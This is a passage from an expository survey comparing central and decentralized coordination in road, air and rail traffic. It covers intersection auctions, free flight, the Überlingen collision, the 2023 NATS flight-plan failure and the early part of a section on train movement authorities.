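*Decentralized approaches for autonomous vehicles coordination* (Gherardini, Cabri and Montangero, 2022) compares four ways of deciding which car crosses an intersection first, using simulations of 80 to 120 cars on a five-by-five grid of streets. In the first two, equipment at the intersection runs an auction. The cooperative version lets all bidders cross in the order of their bids, while the competitive version lets only the winner cross and then holds a new auction. In the third, the cars broadcast their bids to each other, and a newcomer with a higher bid can go ahead of those already waiting. In the fourth, each car shows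 the others a number for its "hurry" instead of bidding. The number rises while the car waits and falls while it moves, and the car with the highest number goes first. Cars close together in a lane pull each other's numbers closer, so they tend to cross as a group.

The average waiting times, in seconds, with the best settings for each method, were:

| Method | Who runs it | 80 cars | 120 cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
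| Cooperative auction | Intersection | 24.6 | 32.2 |
| Hurry | Cars | 33.2 | 45.7 |
| Auction by broadcast | Cars | 77.6 | 83.4 |
| Competitive auction | Intersection | 126.7 | 202.5 |

The best and worst methods are both central, so the rule mattered more than who applied it. The methods had roughly equal information, since all four rank the cars near the intersection by a single number, and the arithmetic is so simple that computing power can hardly have mattered. The broadcast auction lacked some features of the central ones, such as a bonus for bids from crowded lanes, but that doesn't explain its poor result, because the cooperative auction did best with the bonus switched off. The methods were tuned less equally. Gherardini and colleagues report twelve combinations of settings for the hurry method at each level of traffic, four for each central auction and only one for the broadcast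 auction.

*How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with real equipment on a campus in Tokyo. A roadside unit with a laser scanner and a computer took over the steering and speed of any car within 25 meters. In the comparison runs, the unit sent the cars what it detected, and each car planned for itself with Autoware, an open-source driving program. One car was real and the other existed only in the unit's computer model.

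Under central control, the average time to pass the intersection fell from 15.2 to 12.1 seconds, and the car stopped 8.5 meters from a pedestrian instead of 3.2. The roadside computer and the car had the same information, but the roadside computer had a stronger graphics processor than the car's laptop. It also ran a program that Yu and colleagues had trained on a digital copy of that intersection, whereas the car ran Autoware, a general driving system. The roadside computer decided 32 milliseconds sooner, which can't directly account for the three seconds saved, so most of the saving probably came from the program and the coordination. The test doesn't show how much each contributed. Because the cars in the test didn't negotiate at all, the results also provide little evidence about how a coordinator compares with cars that exchange claims.

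Yu and colleagues simulated three Japanese intersections and again found shorter travel times and fewer conflicts with central control. The cars planning for themselves had only their own sensors, so they and the central controller didn't have equal information in this comparison either.

Chamideh's thesis compares two more similar systems, the decentralized parallel method and a central version of it in which one computer plans for all cars. When both had complete information, their collision rates were almost the same. Neither was safe in heavy traffic. Above roughly 400 to 500 cars an hour per lane, the planners increasingly failed to find a collision-free plan in time, and the simulated cars apparently had no safe fallback when that happened. The versions differed in the computing power they needed. Each car in the decentralized version solves a small problem of its own, while the central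 computer has to solve one large problem, which in heavy traffic took longer than the half second between time steps.

### Cars that exchange no messages

A car that relies only on its sensors can't be affected by lost or false messages. In *Passive, decentralized, and fully autonomous intersection access control*, Khoury and Khoury (2014) proposed a scheme in which cars use only what they sense and information from beacons, without communicating with each other or a controller. It outperformed both an all-way stop and a traffic light that responds to demand. Khoury and Khoury accept a less than optimal order of cars in exchange for lower cost, better security and more privacy.

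*Communication-free Distributed Control Algorithm for autonomous vehicles at intersections* (Soltani, Levinson and Ramezani, 2025) also uses no beacons. Each car measures the position and speed of the others and estimates when they will reach the intersection. The car expected to arrive first has priority. Another car may cross its path only if it will reach the point where their paths cross at least a second after the first car has cleared it. Since the cars can't compare identification numbers, they break ties at random.

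In simulations with up to 3,600 cars an hour, the average delay was 0.9 seconds, compared with 23.7 seconds when cars crossed strictly in order of arrival. Neither case had a manager, so the difference comes entirely from the rule for crossing order.

The guarantee against collisions holds only if the sensors are perfect, the predictions are accurate and the cars follow their computers' commands almost exactly. Soltani and colleagues found that moderate errors worsened performance. The layout of their intersection also helps, because each turn has its own lane and a car's position therefore shows where it is going. On a single-lane road, like the one VanMiddlesworth and colleagues simulated, position alone wouldn't show this, and a building on the corner could hide the car altogether.

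### Where a manager gets more cars through

A central manager has no advantage in light traffic because there is no queue to put in order. *Decentralized intersection management through peer-to-peer technology* (Adams and Rutherford, 2015) compared two decentralized methods with a central reservation system and found similar delays for all three in light traffic. In heavier traffic, one decentralized method had less delay than the central system, while the other, which stored knowledge of the intersection's use in a table spread across the cars, had more. *Performance Analysis of Centralized Vs Decentralized Control of an Intelligent Autonomous Intersection* (2022) measured throughput as well as delay and also found decentralized control better, but the two systems used different control techniques, so the result may have little to do with centralization.

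A manager has an advantage when the cars' own rule wastes space, as the claim protocol does by giving stopped cars precedence. At 0.4 cars per second, when traffic under that protocol may already back up, the traffic light in the same simulation delayed cars only slightly more than it did on an empty road.

When traffic is near capacity, throughput depends mostly on cars crossing in groups, which they can do without a manager. In Soltani and colleagues' scheme, once cars fill more than a quarter of the space on the approaches, those farther back wait while a queue from a crossing direction clears. Peak throughput, measured over one-minute intervals, was 855 cars an hour per lane, compared with 835 for a traffic light that adjusts its green time to the queues. Over all eight lanes, that is 6,840 cars an hour. Cars in a lane keep at least one second apart and at most two streams can cross at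 the same time, so no method could exceed 7,200, and even a perfect manager would have added only about 5%.

A manager might still distribute the waiting better. When one road carried twice as much traffic as the others, some queues grew longer under Soltani and colleagues' scheme than at the light, which gives green to the longest queue. A manager in contact with the managers at neighboring intersections could also prepare for a group of cars that has just left the previous intersection, as a green wave does. Cars that react only to what is near the intersection can't do this, because the group is still out of range.

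## Aircraft separation by controllers and by pilots

An airliner can't stop in midair the way a car can stop before an intersection, so air traffic control tries to keep aircraft from getting near each other. It works in layers that act hours, minutes and seconds ahead.

### Flow managers, controllers and TCAS

Flow managers compare planned flights with what the runways and airspace can handle. If too many aircraft would arrive at once, the managers hold some at their departure airports, where waiting is safe and uses little fuel. This layer relies on central computers, as the British flight-planning failure of August 2023 showed.

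Each sector, or block of airspace, has a controller who follows the traffic on radar and gives pilots headings and altitudes by radio. Pilots need the controller's permission to change route or altitude. Two aircraft under radar control must typically stay 5 nautical miles (9 kilometers) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet (300 meters) apart vertically (Hoekstra, 2002, *Free Flight with Airborne Separation Assurance*). A conflict is a predicted breach of these limits, so most conflicts would not end in a collision even if nobody acted.

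The last layer is an onboard device, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It calculates the paths of nearby aircraft from the signals of their transponders, radios that report altitude. At cruising altitude, it alerts the crew 48 seconds before the closest approach. At 35 seconds, it instructs them to climb or descend. The BFU, Germany's aircraft accident investigation agency, gives these thresholds in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), on a collision near the town of Überlingen. If both aircraft have TCAS, the devices coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

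TCAS needs no ground equipment, but both it and the controller's radar get an aircraft's altitude from its transponder, so a broken transponder weakens both.

### Why one controller can handle only so many aircraft

Ten aircraft in a sector form 45 pairs that could come too close, and twenty form 190. Conflicts therefore grow roughly with the square of the traffic, but the sector still has one controller. The pilots also share a radio channel on which only one person can speak at a time.

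Hoekstra explains that controllers prevent situations in which they would have to handle two conflicts at once. They may keep two aircraft on the same route at different altitudes even if neither would catch up with the other. They also concentrate traffic on fixed routes called airways, so that they mainly need to watch the crossings and any aircraft that overtakes or changes altitude. This is safe, but aircraft fly longer routes at less efficient altitudes, and much of the sky stays empty.

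Dividing a busy sector between two controllers reduces each one's workload, but they then have to coordinate and hand over every aircraft that crosses the new boundary. With very small sectors, this extra work could outweigh the reduction.

Controllers need larger margins between aircraft when they have less information. When Hoekstra wrote, aircraft crossing the Atlantic beyond radar range followed parallel tracks 60 nautical miles apart, twelve times the usual minimum under radar.

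### Free flight

Under free flight, pilots would be responsible for keeping their aircraft apart and would choose their own routes and altitudes. Only flow management would remain on the ground.

The main argument for free flight is that the number of crews grows with the traffic. In Hoekstra's simulations of direct routes at the average density of Western European traffic, each aircraft had about one conflict an hour. A controller handling a sector with 20 such aircraft would have to resolve 10 conflicts an hour, since each conflict involves two aircraft. With three times the traffic, 60 aircraft would have about three conflicts an hour each. The controller would face 90 an hour, or one every 40 seconds, while each crew would still have about 20 minutes between conflicts.

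Hoekstra and colleagues at NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory, developed a version of free flight with NASA and the Dutch aviation authority. It works like this:

1. Each aircraft broadcasts its identity, position, altitude and velocity over a radio system called ADS-B.
2. A computer in each cockpit assumes that every aircraft will continue in a straight line. The closest approach to another aircraft is then at time t = −(d · v)/(v · v), where d is the other aircraft's position relative to one's own and v is its relative velocity.
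3. If the two would come too close within five minutes, the computer finds the shortest displacement that restores the required distance. It divides this by the time left, which gives the necessary change in velocity.
4. The crew chooses a horizontal or vertical maneuver and ends it as soon as the conflict disappears.

Suppose two airliners will pass 3 nautical miles apart in five minutes. Each aircraft's computer assumes that the other aircraft will do nothing, so it plans to shift its own path by the full 2 miles needed. This takes a change in velocity of 24 knots, which is at most a three-degree turn for an aircraft flying at 480 knots. Both computers work from the same geometry, so they direct the aircraft in opposite directions without negotiating. If both crews respond, about half of each maneuver is enough. When the aircraft are exactly head-on, the geometry doesn't determine which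 way to turn, so both turn right.

The five-minute lookahead was a compromise. Aircraft on a head-on course need about three minutes for a turn that is comfortable for passengers, and looking more than five minutes ahead mostly added unnecessary maneuvers.

### The NLR experiments

Hoekstra's team tested the system with 18 airline pilots in a flight simulator, at up to three times the average Western European traffic density. They also raised the conflict rate to about nine an hour per aircraft, three times what that density would produce. They wanted to see what problems an overloaded crew would have, but the first crew to finish apparently hadn't felt busy, since they asked what would happen when it got busy.

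By the last half-day, pilots rated their mental effort at 27 on a scale from 0 to 150, the same as in earlier experiments with normal cruise flight under a controller. They attributed this to the traffic display, which meant they did not have to picture the traffic from radio messages. At triple traffic density, they rated safety slightly lower than on today's controlled flights, but the difference was not statistically significant.

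In the first version, the computers had no data on other aircraft's planned turns or level-offs, so conflicts could appear at short notice, and crews radioed each other to ask what they intended. The team considered having aircraft broadcast their flight plans, but instead chose the simpler remedy of marking on the cockpit display the headings, speeds and climb rates that would create a conflict, and forbidding pilots to choose them. Crews no longer needed to know what others intended, as long as everyone followed the rule. Because aircraft don't broadcast their flight plans, they also reveal less about their routes, although anyone nearby with a receiver can pick up their positions.

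Some computer simulations tested situations that seem to call for a coordinator. In one, 16 aircraft that could not change altitude flew toward the center of a circle, and they got through without breaching the minimum distances. In another, a single aircraft flew at a row of others that were already as close together as the rules allow. The row shifted like a wave and opened a gap to let it through.

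Hoekstra also reports that crews could still manage at more than ten times the current traffic density, though not yet in a full experiment, whereas controllers in the same setup gave up once traffic had more than doubled. Decentralization may not fully explain the difference. The pilots saw a calculated solution on their screens and could carry it out themselves, while the controllers had to give instructions by voice. A ground computer that calculated solutions and sent them directly to each cockpit might remove much of this bottleneck. The trials also relied heavily on pilots' opinions, and collisions are too rare for a trial with 18 pilots to measure their risk.

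Free flight tolerates the loss of a single component well. If conflict detection fails on one aircraft, the other aircraft still avoids it. Under central control, losing one radar screen affects every pair of aircraft in the sector. However, aircraft in free flight all use the same method and usually get their positions from satellite navigation, so a software error or jamming could disable conflict detection on many of them at once.

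### Conflicts that cause other conflicts

An aircraft that turns to avoid one neighbor may come too close to another. Researchers measure this with the domino effect parameter:

(conflicts with avoidance − conflicts without) / conflicts without.

If 100 conflicts would arise with every aircraft on its original course, and 130 arise when aircraft avoid each other, the ratio of extra conflicts to original ones is 0.3. Traffic is less stable when this ratio is high, because resolving conflicts creates more new ones.

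*System Performance Characteristics of Centralized and Decentralized Air Traffic Separation Strategies* (Krozel et al., 2001) found that centralized separation was more stable and more efficient than decentralized separation, likely because a coordinator can check a maneuver against all the traffic before choosing it. But the comparison assumed that everyone had perfect information, without the errors and delays that a real coordinator would have to overcome.

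This result doesn't contradict Hoekstra's. He compared computer-assisted pilots with the human controllers of his time, while Krozel and colleagues compared two strategies under ideal conditions. Both can be right if free flight handles more traffic than a human controller using a radio, but less efficiently than an ideal central computer.

### Why controllers still separate aircraft

*iFly Publishable Final Activity Report* (Blom and Klompstra, 2012) still described a complete transfer of responsibility for separation to pilots as promising after a European research project that ran from 2007 to 2011. Free flight has not become normal practice in busy airspace, probably because of several obstacles.

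Free flight relieves only part of the air traffic system. Hoekstra's experiments concerned the upper airspace, where aircraft can spread out, but capacity often runs short closer to airports, where aircraft have to merge into a sequence for the runway. Free flight doesn't add runways, and someone still has to decide the landing order.

The transition is also difficult, because for years some aircraft would have the equipment and others would not. Hoekstra's team tested three ways of handling this:

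| Arrangement | Equipped aircraft | Aircraft without equipment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Split by altitude | Fly freely above a certain level | Stay below it |
| Protected airways | May leave the airways and cross them if there is no conflict | Stay on the airways |
| Fully mixed | Fly freely | Also fly direct routes, but controllers steer them out of the way |

In the fully mixed arrangement, controllers looked eight minutes ahead and pilots looked five, so controllers could resolve a conflict before the pilots received an alert. Pilots seemed to find this arrangement the easiest, while controllers found it the hardest. Each arrangement shifted work from one group to the other, and none was clearly best. The fully mixed arrangement also gives airlines the least reason to buy the equipment, since aircraft without it get direct routes too.

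Another obstacle is that controllers would find it hard to take over suddenly if free flight failed, because they wouldn't have been directing the traffic. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) warned that free flight could affect controllers much as a high degree of automation does, because they would lose authority and information.

Parts of the idea have survived. In *NASA Langley and NLR Research of Distributed Air/Ground Traffic Management*, Ballin, Hoekstra and colleagues describe a successor that divides information, decisions and responsibility among crews, controllers and airlines. Most airliners in Europe and the United States now broadcast their positions by ADS-B. In much of Europe's upper airspace, airlines can plan direct routes instead of following airways. Over some oceans, crews can use the broadcasts of nearby aircraft to request a climb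 or descent that passes closer to them than usual. In all these cases, pilots and airlines have more information and choice, but they still need the controller's permission.

### Negotiating a plan under supervision

Decentralization may be easier in flow management, where there are hours to reach an agreement. *Iterative Negotiation and Oversight* (Im, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for the managers of several sectors to agree on how to reroute traffic. Each manager wants to keep its own costs low, and they trade tokens to persuade each other.

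In each turn, one manager picks the option with the highest profit for itself:

profit = b × (tokens received − tokens paid) − cost,

where b is the value the manager places on a token, which it keeps secret. Picking an option raises the price that the manager will pay if the group adopts it. The tokens are shared equally among all managers, including the one that pays.

Suppose manager A prefers route 1, and route 2 would cost it 3. Manager B prefers route 2, and route 1 would cost it 5. Both value a token at 1, and each choice adds two tokens to the price, one for each manager. After both have picked their favorite twice, A would pay a net 2 tokens for route 1. It would receive 2 tokens for route 2, which would reduce its cost from 3 to 1. A therefore switches to route 2, and they agree. The total cost is 3, compared with 5 for route 1, and neither manager had to reveal what a token is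 worth to it.

Trading doesn't guarantee a good plan, since all the proposals might be poor. Im and colleagues therefore add a central authority that influences the negotiation without choosing the result. If any manager has promised more tokens than it holds, the authority tells the managers to give more weight to shared costs in their next proposals, and they negotiate again. The authority can also impose a kind of tax on the trades.

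Im and colleagues proved that the process always ends after a finite number of steps. In a test case based on a U.S. rerouting program, the managers reliably reached agreement. The tax rate set the balance between how efficient the plan was and how quickly the managers agreed on it.

The method assumes that managers follow the protocol even though they are self-interested. Although it keeps token values secret, it reveals some operating costs, which the managers share with each other or the authority can calculate. The authority is not essential to the trading, so if it failed, the managers could presumably still agree on a plan, though perhaps a worse one.

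### The collision at Überlingen

Late on July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner from Moscow and a Boeing cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both were under the control of the center in Zurich, Switzerland. The BFU reconstructed the last two minutes:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 128 | A warning system in Karlsruhe, Germany, alerts controllers there, who try to phone Zurich but can't get through |
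| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The Zurich controller instructs the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both start to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't hear it |
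| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

The controller had only three aircraft to handle, but he was working at two screens with separate radio frequencies. The third aircraft, a delayed Airbus approaching a nearby airport, took up most of his attention. The center's second controller had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. When the controller saw the Tupolev descend, he considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds and did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until 8 seconds before the collision.

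A single maintenance job removed several protections. Technicians had switched the radar system to a reduced mode, which turned off a visual warning that would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. The controller didn't know it was off. The technicians had also disconnected the main phone lines, and the backup had a fault. An audible warning did sound 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room heard it.

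FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide, the Swiss company that ran the center, accepted criticism of its controller training and safety management.

### Which instruction prevails

According to the BFU, either the controller or TCAS alone could have prevented the collision. The controller's instruction came too late to keep the required distance, but the aircraft would have missed each other if TCAS had not issued its own instructions. They would also have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS.

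| Tupolev | Boeing | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Descends, following the controller | Stays level | No collision |
| Climbs, following TCAS | Descends, following TCAS | No collision |
| Descends, following the controller | Descends, following TCAS | Collision |

A copilot on the Tupolev pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, and the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The rules did not clearly establish which instruction the crew should follow. The crew's manual prohibited maneuvers against a TCAS instruction, but it also described visual observation and obeying the controller as the most important means of avoiding collisions. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. Procedures from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, let pilots use their own judgment.

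TCAS could reverse its instructions only if, among other conditions, the aircraft had already swapped their vertical order and were more than 100 feet apart. The two aircraft were descending almost together, so they never met that condition. Engineers had developed an improved version before the accident. In a later simulation, it reversed the instructions in time, provided that the Boeing's crew obeyed.

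In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller gives a contrary instruction before, during or after the TCAS one. The only exception would be a maneuver too dangerous to carry out. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, an analysis on a website for pilots, notes that ICAO now agrees that TCAS comes first.

The choice of which instruction comes first matters, because a rule that always put the controller first would not have prevented this collision. The controller had given an instruction only to the Tupolev, which would still have descended. The Boeing's crew had no contrary instruction from the controller, so they would still have followed TCAS and descended too, and the aircraft would have collided with both crews obeying the rule. Putting TCAS first works because it instructs both crews at almost the same moment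 and makes sure that they move in opposite directions. It also recalculates the danger every second, much more often than the controller's radar picture refreshed.

The controller also has to know when TCAS has taken over. ICAO's procedures already barred controllers from interfering with an aircraft's path once its crew had reported a TCAS instruction, but this rule works only if the controller hears the report. The Boeing's crew reported their instruction 23 seconds after receiving it, partly talking over each other, while the Airbus was calling on the other frequency. The BFU therefore recommended that aircraft send TCAS instructions to controllers automatically.

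TCAS instructions override the controller's only while the danger lasts. Once TCAS announces that the aircraft are clear of each other, the crew reports to the controller and returns to the assigned altitude.

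## The British flight-planning failure of August 2023

Controllers use radar and radio to keep aircraft apart, but they also need to know where each aircraft is going. NATS, the company that controls aircraft en route over the United Kingdom, gets this information from flight plans, which airlines must file before flying through controlled airspace. On August 28, 2023, a public holiday and one of the busiest days of the year, the system that processes these plans stopped for almost six hours. Radar and radio kept working, but about a quarter of the flights expected in British airspace that day didn't fly there.

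NATS published two reports on the failure. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the British regulator, also appointed an independent panel, whose findings are in the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

### How one valid plan stopped the system

An airline sends a flight plan to Eurocontrol, the organization that coordinates air traffic across Europe. Eurocontrol adds waypoints, the named positions that define a route, and forwards the plan to the countries along the way. At NATS's control center in Swanwick, a program finds where the route enters and leaves British airspace, extracts the British section, and passes it to the system that shows controllers their traffic.

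The plan that stopped the program was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, and it complied with all international rules. The program had two lists to work with, the airline's original waypoints and Eurocontrol's longer version. It found the entry point easily. To find the exit point, it took the likeliest waypoint from the longer list and looked for the same name in the original. If the name wasn't there, it tried the next waypoint along the route:

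| Waypoint tried | In the airline's original plan? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SITET, the actual exit point | No | Rejected |
| ETRAT | No | Rejected |
| DVL, Deauville in France | Yes, but there DVL meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota | Accepted |

The two places called DVL are about 4,000 nautical miles apart, but the program matched only the names. As a result, it placed the flight's exit from British airspace long before its entry.

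The panel estimates that more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a name with another waypoint. Duplicates rarely cause trouble, and NATS found that six conditions had to coincide for this failure. For example, if the airline's plan had named the actual exit point, the search would have ended there. NATS's design guide described a step that would have made the program ignore the duplicate, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, accidentally left it out. Testing didn't reveal the omission, and the program processed more than 15 million plans over five years before one did.

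### Why the backup stopped too

When the program produced an impossible route, it disconnected itself to keep wrong data from reaching controllers. The backup took over immediately, received the same plan and also disconnected itself, leaving NATS without either system less than 20 seconds after the plan arrived.

The two systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, but they ran the same software, so this was a common-cause failure. For this plan their failures were perfectly correlated, and the backup added no protection. NATS and the manufacturer told the panel that the backup was mainly for hardware faults, against which it would still have helped.

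Different software in the backup might have handled the plan correctly. NATS uses different backup software for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but considers it too expensive to develop and test for flight plans. It knew of no other air traffic organization that does this for flight plans.

It would have been less disruptive to set the plan aside and carry on with the others. NATS objected that the program couldn't determine whether one plan was faulty or many, and that a missing plan could leave controllers without data on a real aircraft. Later messages also amend earlier ones, so a lost message can corrupt those that follow.

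The panel still concluded that the design should have included a way to quarantine such a plan. Swanwick's staff already correct by hand the few plans that the program rejects on a normal day, so one more would have added little work. The program could have guarded against a wider fault by stopping once several plans in a row had failed. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have kept the backup from receiving a plan that had just stopped the main system.

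### Six hours to remove one message

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 08:32 | Both systems stop, and staff start entering plans by hand |
| 08:59 | Engineers on site try to restart the software |
| 10:12 | A specialist helping from home agrees to come in |
| 10:45 | Eurocontrol announces limits on flights |
| 11:00 | First limit: 360 flights an hour |
| 11:47 | The specialist arrives |
| 12:30 | Limit falls to 60 flights an hour |
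| 12:39 | NATS contacts the manufacturer |
| 12:58 | The manufacturer tells NATS how to isolate the faulty message |
| 13:00 | Limit falls to 30 flights an hour |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | The last limits end |

Restarting the system didn't help, because a separate message system kept each plan until the program confirmed processing it. The program never confirmed this one, so it received the same plan after every restart and stopped again.

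Staff had set up a queue to hold back incoming messages, but it held back only new ones, and the bad plan was already past it. Staff believed that nothing was reaching the program, so they ruled out a single bad plan and looked for a more complex fault. The manufacturer, which had built both systems and understood how they interacted, had a solution within about 20 minutes of the call.

NATS restored the system less than two hours after contacting the manufacturer, so a call at nine o'clock might have ended the failure before the first limit took effect. The repair might also have taken longer without the checks that NATS's engineers had made before the actual call. The engineers had followed their procedures, which called for each level of support to try to fix the problem before contacting the next. No single person was in charge of the whole response.

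### Why controllers had to restrict traffic

The program processes 700 to 800 plans an hour at busy times, while staff could enter about 60 an hour by hand. They had seven terminals, and each plan took about seven minutes to enter at one of them. All incoming plans came out of a single printer in a format that staff had to translate.

Controllers could work normally at first because their system always stores plans for the next four hours. But airlines keep changing routes and departure times, and staff had to enter these changes by hand too without the program. The stored plans therefore became less accurate well before they ran out at 12:32. NATS sees little benefit in storing plans further ahead, because it estimates that staff could keep up with the changes for only about two hours.

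The first limit, 360 flights an hour, was about 75% of expected demand, so demand was about 480. If controllers had kept accepting all 480 after the stored plans ran out, with staff entering 60 plans an hour, about 420 aircraft an hour would have called controllers who had no plan for them. Radar shows where such an aircraft is, but not where it is due to turn or climb. The controller would have had to enter its details while keeping all the others apart, and the software that predicts conflicts would also have lacked its route.

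NATS had to start limiting traffic well before 12:32, because many aircraft take off hours before they reach British airspace. The limits applied only to departures from Europe and neighboring regions. Most flights from North America were already in the air, and staff gave priority to aircraft that were about to arrive. This left less capacity for new departures, and the limit fell to 30 flights an hour, half the number of plans that staff could enter. Traffic managers looked for flights beyond the limits that controllers could still handle safely, and let 365 take off.

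Neither NATS nor the panel found any safety incident that resulted from the failure. NATS kept flights safe by reducing traffic to what controllers could handle with the information they had. In its preliminary report, NATS (2023) reported 5,592 flights in British airspace that day, compared with a forecast of 7,536. Some of the missing flights avoided British airspace, and airlines canceled the others.

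Delay statistics reflect little of this disruption. NATS counted 575 delayed flights with a total delay of 65,250 minutes, or nearly two hours each. Canceled flights add no minutes to that total, although their passengers may arrive days late. The CAA estimates that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 of them had their flights canceled, and 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours.

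More staff could have increased the fallback's capacity. NATS estimates that about 200 extra people, on duty around the clock for the seven busiest months, could do 80% of the program's work for £10.75 million a year. NATS considers this too expensive and expects typing errors to create a safety risk, and the panel agreed.

The extra staff would have cost about £54 million over the program's five years in service, less than the £75 million to £100 million that the panel estimates this one failure cost. But the staff would have prevented only part of that loss, and quarantining one flight plan could have prevented all of it, presumably for much less money.

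### Why the disruption outlasted the repair

Once the program was running again, it processed the next four hours of plans in about nine minutes. At the usual busy rate, four hours of plans is around 3,000, which staff would have needed about two days to enter by hand.

Passengers had to wait much longer. Airlines received the first formal notice at 10:45, more than two hours after the failure began, and several smaller airports and airlines first heard of it from the news. Nobody could tell them how long the failure would last. By 12:30 Gatwick, one of London's main airports, was asking airlines to cancel 80% of their flights. NATS lifted the last limits on air traffic that evening, but few aircraft were left to use the capacity. At 20:30 Gatwick expected four arrivals an hour instead of the usual 20 or so.

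Many aircraft and crews were in the wrong place by then, and some crews had reached their maximum working hours. There were also few spare seats. If flights are normally 90% full, rebooking the passengers of one canceled flight takes all the empty seats on nine later flights. Some passengers didn't complete their journeys until the following weekend.

Airlines and airports told the panel that an earlier warning would have helped them prepare, even if the problem had turned out to be minor. NATS worried that such warnings could cause more disruption than they prevent. The panel recommended that NATS consider giving earlier notice and frequent updates.

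### Two failures in the United States

Earlier in 2023, the United States had lost a different central source of flight information, the NOTAM system, which tells pilots about closed runways, broken navigation equipment and restricted airspace. Nolen (2023), in *Written Statement Of Billy Nolen, Acting Administrator Federal Aviation Administration*, told the Senate that the system became unreliable late on January 10. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had three backup databases in two cities, but switching to a backup did not solve the problem.

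The FAA (2023) found that contractors had accidentally deleted files while trying to synchronize the live database with a backup. Synchronization keeps a backup up to date, but it can also copy damage from one database to the other.

Pilots can normally also get notices by telephone from Flight Service, but the outage affected that too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Aviation Administration’s (FAA’s) Troubled NOTAM System Has Been on Congress’s Radar*. The FAA had no reports of disruption overnight, but as the morning rush approached, Nolen fell back on stopping all departures in the country from about 7:15 to 9:07 a.m. Aircraft already in the air could continue. The outage disrupted more than 11,000 flights, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Says ‘Unintentionally Deleted Files’ Prompted Computer Outage* (2023). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Calls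 for “True Redundancy”* (2023) reports that airlines canceled 1,300.

On April 28, 2025, controllers in Philadelphia who handled approaches to Newark Airport, near New York, lost both radar and radio for up to about 90 seconds. They depended on telecommunications lines from New York, and when the main line failed, the backup line didn't take over. A similar outage followed on May 9.

Accepting fewer flights couldn't help during those seconds, because the aircraft were already on their way in. Their crews had to rely on their last instructions, their own eyes and TCAS. The FAA afterwards limited traffic to 28 arrivals and 28 departures an hour during runway construction, and 34 of each at other times. A shortage of controllers was another reason for these limits. Newark's controllers had no equivalent of the stored plans that had given NATS time to reduce traffic before its controllers ran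 out of information.

### Repairs and replacements

After the NOTAM failure, the FAA added a delay to synchronization so that bad data can't immediately reach a backup, but a delayed copy lacks the most recent notices. The FAA also requires at least two people to be present when anyone works on the database. By 2024 it also had a contingency system (FedScoop, *After 2023 outage that paused flights nationwide, FAA now has backup system*, 2024).

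In April 2026, the FAA shut down the older of the two parts of the NOTAM system and moved thousands of users to a new cloud-based service. It plans to retire the other part later in 2026, according to *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Completes Phase One Overhaul* (2026), published in May. The new service will then be the only authoritative source of notices, so the United States will still depend on one central system.

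For Newark, the FAA installed new fiber-optic lines between New York and Philadelphia. In July 2025 Congress also provided $12.5 billion to modernize air traffic control across the country.

NATS began filtering out plans like the one from Los Angeles soon after the failure, and it installed corrected software three weeks later. This should prevent the same failure, but another unforeseen plan could still stop both the main system and its identical backup. The panel therefore recommended that NATS review where it uses different software for backups. A replacement for the whole system is due in 2030, after NATS missed earlier targets in the 2000s and in 2015. The panel expects the staff who know how to maintain the old system to have retired by then.

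## Train control and permission to move

Pilots can turn or climb to avoid another aircraft, but a train driver can only speed up or slow down. Slowing down also takes a long distance, because steel wheels have little grip on steel rails. A train traveling at 40 meters per second (144 km/h) that brakes at 0.8 m/s² needs a kilometer to stop. A car that brakes ten times as hard from the same speed needs 100 meters. In fog or on a curve, a driver often can't see a kilometer ahead, so a train that comes into view may already be too close to stop for.

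Railways let a train move only with permission from someone who knows the track ahead is free. Permission to run up to a stated point is called a movement authority. Unlike a reservation at Dresner and Stone's intersection, a movement authority usually has no time slot. If a train is late, its authority remains valid and other trains wait. This wastes some capacity, but no driver has to arrive within a fraction of a second.

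Stopping is a better fallback for trains than for most vehicles. No other train gets permission to enter the track that a stopped train occupies, whereas a stopped car on a road can be a hazard.

### From blocks to radio

Railways traditionally divide the track into fixed blocks, sections that only one train may occupy at a time. Equipment on the track detects whether a block is free, and a signal at the entrance shows drivers whether they may go in.

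Where tracks join or cross, a system called an interlocking clears a signal only if all the points (the movable rails that guide a train from one track to another) are locked in the right position and no other train has a conflicting route. Signalers and the timetable determine which train should go where, and the interlocking only blocks unsafe requests.

Level 2 of the European Train Control System (ETCS) sends permission by radio. The Cambrian lines in Wales have used it since 2011. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch explains the equipment there in RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019):

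1. A signaler requests a route, and the interlocking checks that it is available.
2. A computer called the radio block center combines the route with the train's location, the gradients and the speed limits, and sends the train a movement authority.
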